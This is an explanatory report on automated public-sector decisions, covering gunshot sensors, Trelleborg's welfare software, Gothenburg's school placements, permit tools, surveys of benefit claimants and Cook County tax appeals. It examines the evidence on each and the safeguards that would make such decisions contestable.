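In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, failed to detect 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five. Its score was 105 ÷ 135, or 78%, below the 90% target. If it had sent another 165 alerts about fireworks, its score would have risen to 270 ÷ 300, or 90%. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* later criticised this incentive to over-report, when the office returned the renewed contract to the police on procedural grounds.

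### Faster arrivals without clear effects on crime

New York's auditors found that officers arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after a ShotSpotter alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. This difference of 1 minute 38 seconds was much smaller than the five-minute difference suggested by public data, which mixed shootings with robberies and other urgent calls. The police replied that the real gain was larger because witnesses hesitate before they call, and they may be right, but nobody recorded those delays.

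The sensors help most clearly with shootings that nobody reports. Of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, 33 had no matching 911 call. Undark's *In Some Cities, Second Thoughts About Gunshot Detection Sensors* quotes a much higher figure, offered in the system's defence, of more than 80% of shootings prompting no call. Both figures could be true if unreported gunfire usually leaves no evidence, because the police would then rarely confirm it.

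Studies have found little evidence that gunshot sensors save lives or help police catch more gunmen, even though faster arrival should help with both. Eric Piza of Northeastern University and colleagues studied the sensors in Kansas City and Chicago. Police detected gunfire and reached it sooner, according to Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn't reduce crime*. But the number of gun victims didn't fall, and police were no more likely to solve shootings, Piza told Route Fifty for *In some cities, second thoughts about gunshot detection sensors* (2024). Chicago's police did recover more guns where they had sensors.

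A New York University project that receives funding from ShotSpotter evaluated gunshot sensors in St. Louis and found a significant drop in gun violence, but most studies found the opposite, according to *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*. Two research reviews from 2026 also found no consistent benefit to public safety, according to *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026). The reviews mostly covered ShotSpotter, while Phoenix uses a different system, FireFLY. Phoenix police say FireFLY cut response times from 18 minutes to 12 in the areas it covers, but a commander acknowledged that too many things had changed to credit it with the fall in crime there.

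Time spent on alerts may also delay other work. In June 2023, New York police officers spent 427 hours at scenes where they couldn't confirm a shooting, counting only one officer per visit. Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that ShotSpotter caused Chicago police to dispatch officers a minute later to reports of shots fired, according to Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*.

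Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors in September 2024. In the areas that lost the sensors, responses to the most urgent calls became 4.2 minutes faster on average, according to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. The vendor, SoundThinking, replied in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis had no peer review or published method and didn't account for the seasons. The last objection is serious, because the study compared the six months before the switch-off with the six months after, and so mostly summer with winter. The study also left out responses to gunfire. Its author, Robert Vargas, told the city council that one before-and-after comparison "cannot carry that weight", but that the predicted catastrophe hadn't happened, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid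 delays from Procurement Department*.

### Votes on the sensors

Residents have had more say over gunshot sensors than over traffic signals, mainly because the sensor contracts expire. Detroit's council voted five to four to renew its contract, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). In December 2026 Phoenix's council voted eight to one to approve up to $6.1 million for another five years. Chicago voters overwhelmingly supported bringing the technology back, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*.

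Voters can reasonably want police to come quickly even if crime doesn't fall. But in a citywide vote, people who live far from any sensor help decide how often police visit those who live near one. American cities have placed the sensors disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods. New York's auditors found that sensors were generally in areas with many shootings, so the residents who could gain most from faster help also get most of the mistaken visits. A city could publish the number of alerts, confirmed shootings and police stops in each neighbourhood before a vote on renewal.

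### When an officer acts on the alert

A gunshot alert doesn't affect any particular person until police arrive. Suppose an alert reports several shots from an automatic weapon, and two minutes later officers see a man walking away from the location. The noise may have been fireworks, but the officers expect an armed suspect. If they stop and search him, he temporarily loses his freedom and may be charged with something unrelated to gunfire. Police can correct the record of the noise by later marking the alert "unfounded", but that doesn't undo the search.

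A gunshot alert gives officers much weaker grounds for searching someone than for going to the scene. New York's contract requires the system to locate gunfire to within 25 metres, but the microphones can't identify who fired. Officers also can't get a description of a suspect or ask questions, as they might with a 911 caller.

The audit counted officers' hours, but not the people they stopped. If officers had stopped one person at one in ten of the 818 scenes where they couldn't confirm a shooting in June 2023, they would have stopped about 82 people that month.

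A city can let a gunshot alert send a patrol immediately and still require a human judgement before police stop anyone. Officers would need a reason besides the alert, such as a witness's description or a visible weapon, and would record both. The person stopped could then learn that a sensor had brought the police, and a lawyer could ask for the sensor's recording and challenge the officer's own reason for the stop.

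## Case reports of benefits, school places and permits decided by software

Software in Swedish towns has issued decisions about individual residents since 2017. In Trelleborg it decides whether some households get next month's money for food and rent. In 2020 Gothenburg used software to place about 12,000 pupils in schools. Both systems followed fixed rules, so they probably would not have appeared in New York's register.

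### Monthly aid in Trelleborg

Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in the far south of Sweden, was the country's first municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, the payments for people who can't cover basic costs any other way. The process, as Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, and AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020) describe it, works like this:

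1. A new applicant meets a caseworker, and they agree on a plan for finding work.
2. The household reapplies every month, usually online, and reports its income and expenses.
3. The software compares the figures with the previous month's and looks up tax, income and student loan records from seven public agencies.
4. It checks that the applicant has a current plan. Someone who can't work needs a certificate.
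5. If little has changed, the software issues a decision. If a lot has changed, it stops and passes the application to a caseworker.

The town built the system by filming a caseworker at work and programming the software to repeat the steps. The software logs in to the case files as a caseworker would. Lupita Svensson, who studies social work at Lund University, warned that software built this way can also copy the office's norms and values. If caseworkers had been too strict about medicine costs, for example, the software would be too.

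The last step is the best part of the design. A tenant's one-off back payment would make their income jump, so a caseworker would probably read the application before the town stopped any money. This protection depends on how large a change the town counts as significant. It also doesn't help a household whose first assessment was wrong, because the software compares each month with the one before.

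### How automated the decisions are

According to municipal reports, the software handles 85% of online applications at least partly and 30% entirely. In 2017, 75% of applications came in online. If the 30% figure also applied that year, the software alone decided about 22 of every 100 applications.

The town has described the software's role in different ways. A 2017 municipal report called it "an objective decision-maker". Two years later, a manager told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that the meeting between applicant and caseworker was also an important part of the decision. The town told AlgorithmWatch that every applicant gets an individual assessment, because a caseworker meets them at the start and looks at any new circumstances.

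Trelleborg had a legal reason to emphasise the caseworker. Until Sweden changed its law in 2022, almost everyone except the town and its lawyers thought that municipalities could not delegate decisions to software. But the caseworker from a January meeting doesn't review the June application, so if the software misreads the rent in June, the caseworker can't correct the mistake before the decision goes out. The June decision is solely automated in the ordinary sense, despite the earlier meeting. Nacka, near Stockholm, introduced similar software but had a caseworker consider every suggestion, because it read the law differently from Trelleborg.

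Trelleborg's software can also refuse aid. In October 2018 a manager said approvals were much easier to program, because a refusal can have many reasons and the town has to state them clearly. The software could issue refusals by June 2019, and the town added online appeals in July. Help desk staff print the decision and explain how to appeal, but they don't write the appeal, because they don't want to be responsible if it fails.

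### Time saved and staff moved

AlgorithmWatch reports that a decision that could once take two days now takes less than a minute. This applies only to applications the software decides by itself. If the software decides 30 of 100 online applications almost instantly and the other 70 still take two days, the average falls from two days to 1.4.

Trelleborg had also simplified the process and moved it to its labour market agency in 2015, two years before it automated any decisions. Households that used to wait weeks for a decision may have gained more from that reorganisation than from the software.

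Caseworkers now spend less time on routine applications and more on appeals, complicated refusals and help with finding work. According to municipal reports, more people support themselves and the town spends less on social assistance. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen point out that the savings may come from people finding work as well as from cheaper administration. Lower spending could also mean that eligible people have stopped applying. The online form, for instance, has instructions in English and Arabic, but applicants must complete it in Swedish.

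Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen conclude that automation mostly supported caseworkers' values. They interviewed politicians, managers and caseworkers but no applicants, so the study is useful evidence of how staff experienced the change, but applicants may have seen it differently. The study did not examine whether the decisions were fair or consistent.

Approval rates alone wouldn't show whether the software is more lenient than caseworkers, because it gets the households whose circumstances haven't changed. It could approve 95% of its cases and caseworkers 70% of theirs even if both applied the same standard. For a fairer test, the town could give caseworkers a random sample of the software's cases without showing them its decisions, then compare their decisions with the software's. It could also ask the applicants in that sample whether they understood the decision and knew how to dispute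 it.

### Why twelve social workers resigned

When Kungsbacka, a town south of Gothenburg, introduced the "Trelleborg model" in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, though some later returned. Kungsbacka had still not fully automated any decisions by early 2020, so the social workers were not reacting to fully automated decisions already in use there.

According to a local union representative, staff doubted that automated decisions were legal and objected to moving social assistance from the social services department to the employment department. They feared that a caseworker whose main task was to get a parent into work might not notice that a child needed help. Software that checks only income and expenses would not detect this either. A town could address part of this objection by buying the same software but leaving social assistance with social services.

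### What 136,000 lines of code explained

In June 2018 Simon Vinge, chief economist at the social workers' union Akademikerförbundet SSR, asked Trelleborg how its software reached decisions. After more than a year and a complaint to the parliamentary ombudsman, Vinge received some screenshots and a flow chart but still didn't know what led the software to refuse an application.

The journalist Freddi Ramel asked Trelleborg for the source code. The town refused, arguing that the code was a trade secret, but an administrative court of appeal ruled that it was an official document and had to be released. Under Swedish law, a city may therefore have to disclose its decision rules even if a company wrote them.

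The code had 136,000 lines in 127 files, some of them apparently out of use. AlgorithmWatch could reconstruct the outline of a decision tree, but couldn't be certain how the rules worked without the data and other programs they relied on. The town had also failed to remove from the files the names and social security numbers of about 250 people, apparently current or former welfare clients.

Vinge said that having the code changed nothing, which is true for someone who only wants to know why the town refused their application, but the code can help experts find an error that affects everyone. A set of invented applications would help even more. For example, a journalist could run the same household through the software with rents of 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 kronor and see where the result changes, without using anyone's personal data.

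### Gothenburg's school placements

On 30 April 2020, Gothenburg told parents which schools their children would attend in the autumn. Staff had previously made the placements with spreadsheets, but the city had switched to new software. Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who now researches digital transformation, was one of the parents and describes the case in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule*, edited by Vinge and Fjaestad (2025).

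Sweden's Education Act requires a city to place a child in the school the parents want, unless this would deny another child's justified claim to a school near home. If a city uses distance to choose between children, it should measure the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's software measured distance in a straight line, although a wide river divides the city. It also gave too little weight to parents' choices and used wrong addresses for some schools.

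About a hundred children from Majorna, on the south side, got places in Lindholmen, across the river. The two areas look close on a map, but the journey took a tram, a bus and a boat. The children in Kronblad's son's class were split among eight schools, and four who lived on the same block each got a different one.

The city's own figures should have raised an alarm, as Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020), a press release from the city, shows:

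| Result for families | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Got their first choice | 88% | 78% |
| Got one of their choices | 96% | 87% |
| Got none of their choices | 4% | 13% |

The city warned that the years are hard to compare because parents could list three schools in 2019 and five in 2020. But a longer list should make it easier to get one of the choices, so the 2020 result looks worse when the change is taken into account.

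The city's auditors found that the school authority had ignored warnings from headteachers and the software's developers about straight-line distances. The authority's rules required staff to refer to a supervisor any placement that went against parents' wishes, but staff did not do so. The official who formally made the decisions never saw them. The authority made only a few spot checks. It feared that administrators who reviewed the placements would be tempted to change individual ones.

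That fear had some basis. Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) reports that an outside review found parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on individual caseworkers, although no placement in its sample had been wrongly changed as a result. The authority could have guarded against favouritism and still checked the results, for example by having staff review totals and a list, without names, of every child whose route to school exceeded the city's limit.

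### One wrong place moves several children

An invented example shows why the errors spread. Anna, Bilal and Clara each live near a different school, and each school has one place left. Anna lives on the south bank, 600 metres from North School in a straight line but five kilometres on foot. Clara lives on the north bank, 700 metres from North School.

| Child | Place with walking distances | Place with straight lines |
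|---|---|---|
| Anna | Quay School | North School |
| Clara | North School | Hill School |
| Bilal | Hill School | Quay School |

The software ranks Anna ahead of Clara at North School. Clara then gets the place at Hill School, across the river, because she lives closer to it in a straight line than Bilal does, and Bilal gets the remaining place. All three children end up in the wrong school because the software wrongly measures distance in a straight line.

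Suppose only Bilal's parents appeal. The letter they received says that another child had a stronger claim to Hill School, but they can't tell from it that this child lives across the river. If a court annuls the decision, Hill School will still be full, so the city will have to add a place or take Clara's away, and Clara has nowhere to go until Anna moves. The three children could swap places, but a court considering only Bilal's case can't order that.

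Gothenburg tried to repair the damage without moving anyone who wanted to stay. In the spring it made about 500 new offers, mainly to children whose schools were too far from home. The city looked for these children itself, including those whose parents hadn't appealed. Families could also apply to change schools. Of about 2,100 applications, around 500 led to an offer and around 1,600 were refused, often because the school was full, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten* (2020).

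The city could have rerun the whole allocation with walking distances. This would have applied the same lawful rule to everyone, but some children would have lost places they were happy with. The longer a city waits, the more families have planned around the result. It would have been better to publish provisional placements, give parents two weeks to report problems, and run the corrected software once before any place became final.

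Sources disagree about how many children the software misplaced. *AI and Algorithms in Public Sector Decision Making* (Stockholm School of Economics, 2022) gives more than 1,000. Ådahl, a member of parliament, gives more than 1,400 in *En rättssäker digital offentlighet* (2025). Kronblad writes in an article for FEPS (2025) that about 700 had to spend all their lower secondary years at the wrong school. There may be no exact number, because many different allocations would have been lawful and a child could get a different school in each.

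### A lawsuit without the algorithm

Kronblad sued the city in May 2020 to have the software declared unlawful, so that the city would have to redo every placement rather than change one child's. Kronblad argued that the city had fully automated the placements, which the law did not yet allow municipalities to do, and that the software measured distance wrongly. Kronblad submitted an analysis of the actual placements as evidence.

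The city replied that the software was only a decision support tool. According to Kronblad, the city submitted no evidence for this. The administrative court placed the burden of proof on Kronblad, who had to show that software, not officials, had made the decisions. Kronblad had asked the city for the algorithm in about 20 emails but never received it. The court dismissed the case without asking the city for it.

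The auditors' report came out while Kronblad was asking the Supreme Administrative Court to hear the case. It supported Kronblad's arguments about straight-line distances and parents' choices, and Kronblad submitted it as new evidence. The court declined to hear the case and gave no specific reasons. The auditors gave the school board their most serious grade of criticism, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021), but they have no power to assign school places.

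Kronblad later studied the case with Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring of the Stockholm School of Economics. They argue that the code was simple enough to understand and that institutions made it opaque. The school authority avoided looking at the results, then withheld the algorithm, and the courts applied rules of evidence suited to paper files. Kronblad was the plaintiff, so the account of what the court should have done comes from one side of the dispute, but the auditors independently confirmed the main errors.

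The same court ruled differently in a later case. In June 2024 Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg (2024), the city's administrative court, annulled a placement because Gothenburg had broken its own rules. The rules gave first priority to children with an older sibling at the school, but the city had given it to children who had at most one school within the set distance of home. The court noted that the burden of proof can shift to a city, which must be able to account for the basis of its decision. It cited a ruling from 2010, so judges already had some room in 2020 to ask Gothenburg for its evidence without a new law.

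This family could win because it knew the decisive fact, that an older brother attended the school, and the city didn't dispute it. A family in Bilal's position has no such fact to rely on. The law also lets the court only annul a placement, not replace it.

In a motion to the Swedish parliament, Ådahl proposes putting the burden of proof on public bodies that use automated decisions. A body that loses a case would also have to examine the underlying algorithm and offer corrections to other people affected, even if they never appealed. Both changes would have helped in Gothenburg, but neither creates more places at a full school, so a city would still need to find the error before the school year starts.

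### Checking plans and issuing permits

Some "automated permitting" is decision support. After the fires of January 2025, the city and county of Los Angeles began offering software from Archistar that compares plans for new houses with local building rules. It tells applicants what to correct, but staff still review the plans and issue the permit. Seattle's plan-checking tool is also decision support.

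Permits for home solar panels are a case of automated control. A contractor enters the equipment and wiring design into SolarAPP+, a tool from a US national laboratory. The software checks them against the electrical and building codes and issues a permit immediately if the design passes. An inspector visits after the installation. A 2022 California law requires all but the smaller cities and counties to offer such automatic permits for standard home systems.

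Supporters of the Los Angeles software said it could turn weeks or months into hours or days. To judge a promise like this, a city needs to know which part of the wait gets shorter. Say an invented house plan takes 60 days to approve:

- Waiting for a reviewer: 20 days
- Review by staff: 10 hours, spread over 5 days
- Waiting for the architect to make corrections: 35 days

If software cuts the review from ten hours to one, a vendor can advertise a 90% saving, but the owner might get the permit only five days sooner. If the software instead finds mistakes before the architect submits the plan, the staff may spend just as long reviewing it, but the owner could still save a month. A city should measure the time from first submission to permit for similar projects, with and without the software. It should also count how many buildings fail inspection, because a review can be faster when the software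 misses problems.

### Approving by software and refusing by hand

Trelleborg found approvals easier to program than refusals, which suggests a compromise in which software approves every application that clearly meets the conditions and a person decides the rest. Applicants who get what they asked for have nothing to appeal, and nobody loses money or a permit without a human decision.

Automatic approval also gives staff more time for difficult cases. An office with 500 hours for 1,000 applications can spend 30 minutes on each. If software approves 600, staff can spend 75 minutes on each of the other 400. A caseworker could use the extra time to ring a tenant about an unusual payment.

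The city has to define "approval" strictly, because Trelleborg's software can issue partly positive decisions. A household that asks for 8,000 kronor and gets 6,000 has had a quarter of its application refused. Caseworkers also need to know that a case reached them because the software couldn't approve it, not because it recommended refusal. Otherwise automation bias could lead them to refuse the 400 difficult cases too quickly.

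An approval can also harm someone who never applied. Suppose software approves a house extension because the plan shows the boundary two metres away, when it is actually one metre away. The owner has no reason to report the mistake, and the neighbour may learn of it only when the builders arrive. Automatic permits suit solar panels better because panels rarely affect neighbours and an inspector checks the result. For an extension, a city could notify neighbours of the automatic approval and give them time to object before work starts.

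The compromise fails when there isn't enough for everyone. In Gothenburg, approving Anna's place at North School meant refusing Clara. If a rent fund has money for 100 households and 300 eligible households apply on the same morning, 120 of them with simple circumstances, the software could spend the whole fund before a caseworker opens the first complicated file. The remaining households would still have a right to a human decision, but no money would be left. The city could reserve part of the fund for applications that need a human decision, or hold all payments until staff have read every application, which would give up most of the speed.

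Wrong approvals can hurt applicants if the city later asks for the money back. At first, Trelleborg didn't ask applicants to prove their income or expenses, and it normally checked one application in ten. It began requiring some documents in May 2019. If checks were random at that rate, a household that applied monthly and innocently misreported its rent would have a 28% chance of going a whole year without being checked. If it received an extra 1,500 kronor a month, it could then owe 18,000 kronor.

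Reclaiming benefits has caused some of the worst failures of automated government. In another chapter of Vinge and Fjaestad's book, Johan Hirschfeldt describes how Dutch officials demanded repayment of benefits because they assumed that 80% of the applications they had selected were wrong. Even if that figure had been correct, one family in five would have faced an unjustified demand. Australia's government went ahead with its Robodebt scheme although its own legal experts had said the scheme had no legal basis.

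A city that lets software approve benefits should therefore treat a demand for repayment as a new refusal, and have a person check the original application and listen to the household first. If the household gave correct information and the software made the mistake, the city could bear the loss. That would also give it a reason to check more than one application in ten.

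## Surveys of residents and records of who appeals

Trelleborg's online appeals and Britain's right to human intervention protect only the residents who use them. Surveys can show whether residents want a person to make the initial decision, and appeal records show who challenges it. In both sources, averages across all residents poorly reflect the views and behaviour of those with the most to lose.

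### Speed against wrongful refusals

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three surveys of 3,249 people in total in the United States and Britain about using AI to decide benefit claims. In the first survey, 987 Americans, about a fifth of whom received welfare, compared a public servant who took eight weeks with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly refused 5% to 30% more people. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

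On average, participants accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved, so they treated one wrongful refusal as about as bad as 42 weeks of waiting (1 ÷ 0.024). The second survey covered 1,462 people in Britain, almost half of them on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. They accepted 5 points more for each week saved, or 20 weeks of waiting per wrongful refusal. These figures are rough, partly because "5% more" is ambiguous. If staff wrongly refuse 10 claims in 100, "5% more" could mean 15 wrongful refusals or 10.5.

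Benefit recipients were less willing than other people to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the American survey and 5.7 in the British one. The gap is modest, but non-recipients are the majority. They also overestimated recipients' willingness to accept AI, by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, where the researchers paid for accurate guesses. British recipients' guesses about non-recipients were off by less than one point. A council that polls all its residents, or asks its members to imagine being on benefits, will therefore probably overestimate recipients' support for AI.

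In the third survey, 800 Americans, half of them recipients, chose between pairs of AI programs. Compared with non-recipients, recipients gave almost as much weight to wrongful refusals but only about half as much to speed. This weakens the argument that automation mainly helps people who are waiting for money.

The researchers almost always described the AI as less accurate than staff, so the surveys can't show whether recipients would accept a system that made fewer mistakes. When the British survey described the AI and the public servant as equally fast and accurate, the average answer was 45, slightly in favour of the public servant.

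Some of the British participants also learned that a claimant could appeal the AI's decision to a public servant. They believed this, but it didn't significantly affect whether they preferred the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the study, says the right of appeal slightly increased trust. Either way the effect was small, so a city shouldn't expect recipients to welcome automated refusals just because a person will hear their appeal.

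### Trust and a sense of control

People may value the right to challenge a decision more when they don't have it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in Britain short descriptions of officials or AI handling taxes, welfare benefits or bail. Descriptions of efficient AI raised trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. When the description stressed that the AI was hard to understand, replace or challenge, both fell sharply.

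One explanation that fits both studies is that people assume they can challenge an official decision, so they react when told they can't and barely notice when told they can. But the two experiments measured different things: one measured preference for AI, and the other measured trust and control.

The pattern was similar for taxes, benefits and bail. All three are serious matters, so the experiment can't show whether people are more relaxed about a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment from December 2025 in seven countries, including Brazil, China and Germany. The researchers asked how governments should regulate AI, for example by public oversight or industry self-regulation. Preferences varied between countries and between AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. The researchers did not ask whether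 a person should decide each case. To find out which decisions its own residents want a person to make, a city could describe the same software translating a web page, issuing a parking charge and stopping rent aid, and ask the same questions about each.

Many residents asked about AI in city government would not know that their own city already uses it. Yigitcanlar, Corchado Rodriguez and colleagues report that in a survey in Australia, Spain and the United States, more than 75% of people knew about AI in general, but about half didn't know that their local government used it. About 68% didn't know that local governments have, or could have, policies on AI.

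### What people want when the letter arrives

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. Each read an invented letter in which their city accused them of illegal holiday letting. The letter warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave a phone number for objections. It also mentioned an AI system, which the researchers based on the holiday rental model in Amsterdam's register. Amsterdam had not put that model into use by January 2024.

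All the participants wanted to know first why the city suspected them. An information sheet listed how much each characteristic had raised the risk score, such as "street code +3.87", but this didn't tell them what they had done wrong. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one participant said. People who knew little about AI mostly didn't want to know how the model worked, because they couldn't see how knowing this would help them object.

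Some participants became more interested in the system when they imagined being wrongly accused without ever having let their home. An owner with a licence can send a copy, but these owners would have no document to send as proof that they had no guests. Some then wanted to question the system itself, and thought a group of wrongly accused owners would have a better chance than one person.

Participants generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen and could handle unusual cases. Many also asked for an independent person with legal and technical knowledge to help them. Participants agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes wasn't their job, and some wanted the city to talk to them before it sent a warning.

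All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and none faced a real penalty. Benefit recipients with less education or less time may need more help than these participants asked for. A few said they wouldn't have read the information sheet outside the interview, which is a good reason for a city to put the specific accusation and the evidence in the letter itself.

### Who contests a property assessment

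In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the assessor's office uses a machine-learning model to make the first estimate of a home's value, which helps determine the owner's property tax. An owner who thinks the estimate is too high can ask the office's staff to review it, and can also appeal to a separate Board of Review. Filing with the board is free, and its staff offer help.

The Cook County Treasurer's *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025) covers more than two million appeals by homeowners and businesses from 2021 to 2023. The table shows the results for homes.

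| Median household income in the neighbourhood | Assessments appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Rise in tax bills due to all appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $50,000 | 11% | 38% | 9.8% |
| $50,000 to $74,999 | 19% | 36% | 8.0% |
| $75,000 to $99,999 | 25% | 38% | 7.5% |
| $100,000 to $149,999 | 35% | 40% | 6.4% |
| $150,000 or more | 46% | 44% | 5.2% |

Owners in the poorest neighbourhoods get about 42 of every 1,000 assessments reduced, compared with about 199 in the richest. Most of the difference arises because owners in the richest neighbourhoods appeal more often, since the success rates are fairly close.

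Bills rise in every row because the county's local governments still collect roughly the same total. When one owner wins a reduction, others pay more, including homeowners who didn't appeal. Businesses won nearly 90% of the reductions by value, which shifted about $1.9 billion in tax onto homeowners.

Appeals vary with race as well as income. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-Leon and Howard, 2021) found in older Cook County records that minority homeowners were less likely to appeal, less likely to win if they did, and typically got smaller reductions if they won. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026), which used records from 2021 to 2024, also found fewer appeals in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents. But among homes with similar assessed values, appellants in those neighbourhoods won slightly more often. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the first study compared owners,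 the second compared neighbourhoods, and they covered different years. Both suggest that a city should first be concerned about the people who never appeal.

Owners who lose at the Board of Review can appeal to a state tribunal, the Property Tax Appeal Board. In June 2022 it had more than 80,000 unresolved cases, and most cases took over two years. Owners can go to court instead, but they have to pay the tax first.

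These rates may not apply to benefits. A household that loses its rent aid has more at stake than a homeowner whose tax is a few hundred dollars too high, but it is also less likely to be able to pay a representative.

### How much help changes

In Liu's data, 62% of the owners who appealed to the assessor had professional representation. Appellants in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents were less likely to have it.

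Condominium associations often appeal on behalf of every owner in a building, so an owner can benefit without filling in a form. This helps explain why owners in the Loop, Chicago's central district, contested 96% of assessments in 2021. Condominium appeals seem to help owners in poorer areas too. In Armour Square and Oakland, two small, low-income areas where many of these appeals succeeded, appeals raised residential tax bills by 11% and 15%, compared with more than 22% in several other low-income areas.

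Software can also help people appeal. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) recruited 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, and gave all of them a website with filing instructions and evidence about their property. A random half also got an AI chatbot that could answer questions about their case. Of the households with the chatbot, 50.5% filed an appeal without a paid agent, compared with 41.4% of the others.

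The increase was smaller among less-advantaged households, so a chatbot could widen the gap between rich and poor even if it helps both. However, the estimates for separate groups in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* are imprecise, and people who sign up for help with an appeal are probably more eager to file than most.

*Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2025) reports a field experiment in which telling people how much they could expect to save affected whether they appealed, but telling them how often the richest 1% or similar households appealed did not. A letter that estimates the saving may therefore be more effective than one that just encourages people to use their rights.

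### The smallest error rate that appeals can prove

Suppose a city refuses rent aid to 10,000 households, of which 500 appeal and 300 win. The city's error rate is neither the 60% of appeals that succeeded, which a newspaper might report, nor the 3% of all refusals that were overturned, which the city might cite in reply.

The newspaper's figure describes people who chose to appeal, and people with strong cases are more likely to do that. The city's figure treats everyone who stayed silent as rightly refused. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the data support only these limits:

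- Minimum error rate: successful appeals ÷ all refusals = 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3%
- Maximum error rate: (successful appeals + refusals nobody appealed) ÷ all refusals = (300 + 9,500) ÷ 10,000 = 98%

Even the minimum is too high if some people won for reasons other than a mistake. If 30 of the 300 won because their income fell after the refusal or because a reviewer was lenient (as sometimes happens with Dutch parking objections), only 270 appeals reveal a mistake and the minimum drops to 2.7%. Appeal records can therefore prove that a city has made at least a certain number of mistakes, but they can't rule out many more.

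### Why few appeals can mean many mistakes

A low appeal rate may mean that a city rarely makes mistakes or that people rarely challenge them. Take two invented benefit offices, and assume that every wronged household that appeals wins:

| | Riverside office | Hilltop office |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 200 | 50 |
| Share of wronged households that appeal | 10% | 80% |
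| Successful appeals | 20 | 40 |

If the city judged its offices by successful appeals, it would investigate Hilltop, although Riverside makes four times as many mistakes.

The Dallas chatbot trial is good evidence that residents who don't appeal aren't necessarily satisfied. Because the researchers assigned the chatbot at random, the two groups should have been about equally happy with their assessments. Yet about nine more households in every 100 appealed when they had help. In *My Taxes are Too Darn High*, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2020) also found that the trouble of filing and views about fairness significantly affected who protested.

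But a low appeal rate doesn't prove there are hidden mistakes either. The Cook County Treasurer notes that Chicago's 2021 reassessment lowered the initial values of many homes in poorer areas, which probably gave their owners less reason to appeal.

Errors in property tax assessments are easier to measure because researchers can compare a home's assessed value with its sale price, whether or not the owner appealed. Refusals of rent aid have no similar benchmark, so the city has to reopen some of the files itself to find out how many refusals are wrong.

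### Corrections that don't wait for an appeal

A city can choose which files to reopen by looking for signs that a decision may be wrong, such as two databases that give different incomes for the same household. Suppose 1,250 of its 10,000 refusals are wrong and staff have time to recheck 1,000. They would find about 125 mistakes if they picked files at random, but about 400 if they picked files with conflicting records and 40% of those refusals were wrong.

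With this approach, staff find only the kinds of mistake they thought to look for. If every database repeats the same wrong income, the records won't conflict. A random audit can find such cases if staff look beyond those records. If the city used 600 of its checks for conflicting records and 400 for a random sample, it would correct about 290 mistakes instead of 400, but it could also estimate its overall error rate to within about three percentage points. That trade-off seems worthwhile, at least in the first year of a new system and after any major change to it.

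One successful appeal can also help people who never filed one. If the tenant with the misread back payment wins, the city can reopen the cases of other households with back payments. Those households then wouldn't have to find the same fault themselves, which Yurrita and colleagues' participants didn't think was their job. The reviewer must record why the tenant won, because nobody can search for similar cases from a note that reads "appeal upheld". Someone outside the department should also read the recorded reasons, because a department that might have to repay hundreds of households has an incentive to settle the first case quietly as an exception.

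When a model treats a whole class of cases wrongly, replacing it can do more than any number of appeals, though this can't help a household whose problem is unique, such as a letter that a clerk lost. Cook County's older method overvalued cheaper homes relative to expensive ones. Liu estimates that the machine-learning model that replaced it roughly halved this bias in Chicago in 2021. The assessment of a $200,000 home fell by about 19% relative to that of a home worth about $543,000, which could save the cheaper home's owner around $660 a year. Owners didn't have to file anything to benefit, and later appeals by wealthier owners did not undo the improvement. The estimate is less certain than the number of sales suggests, because it compares only three areas.

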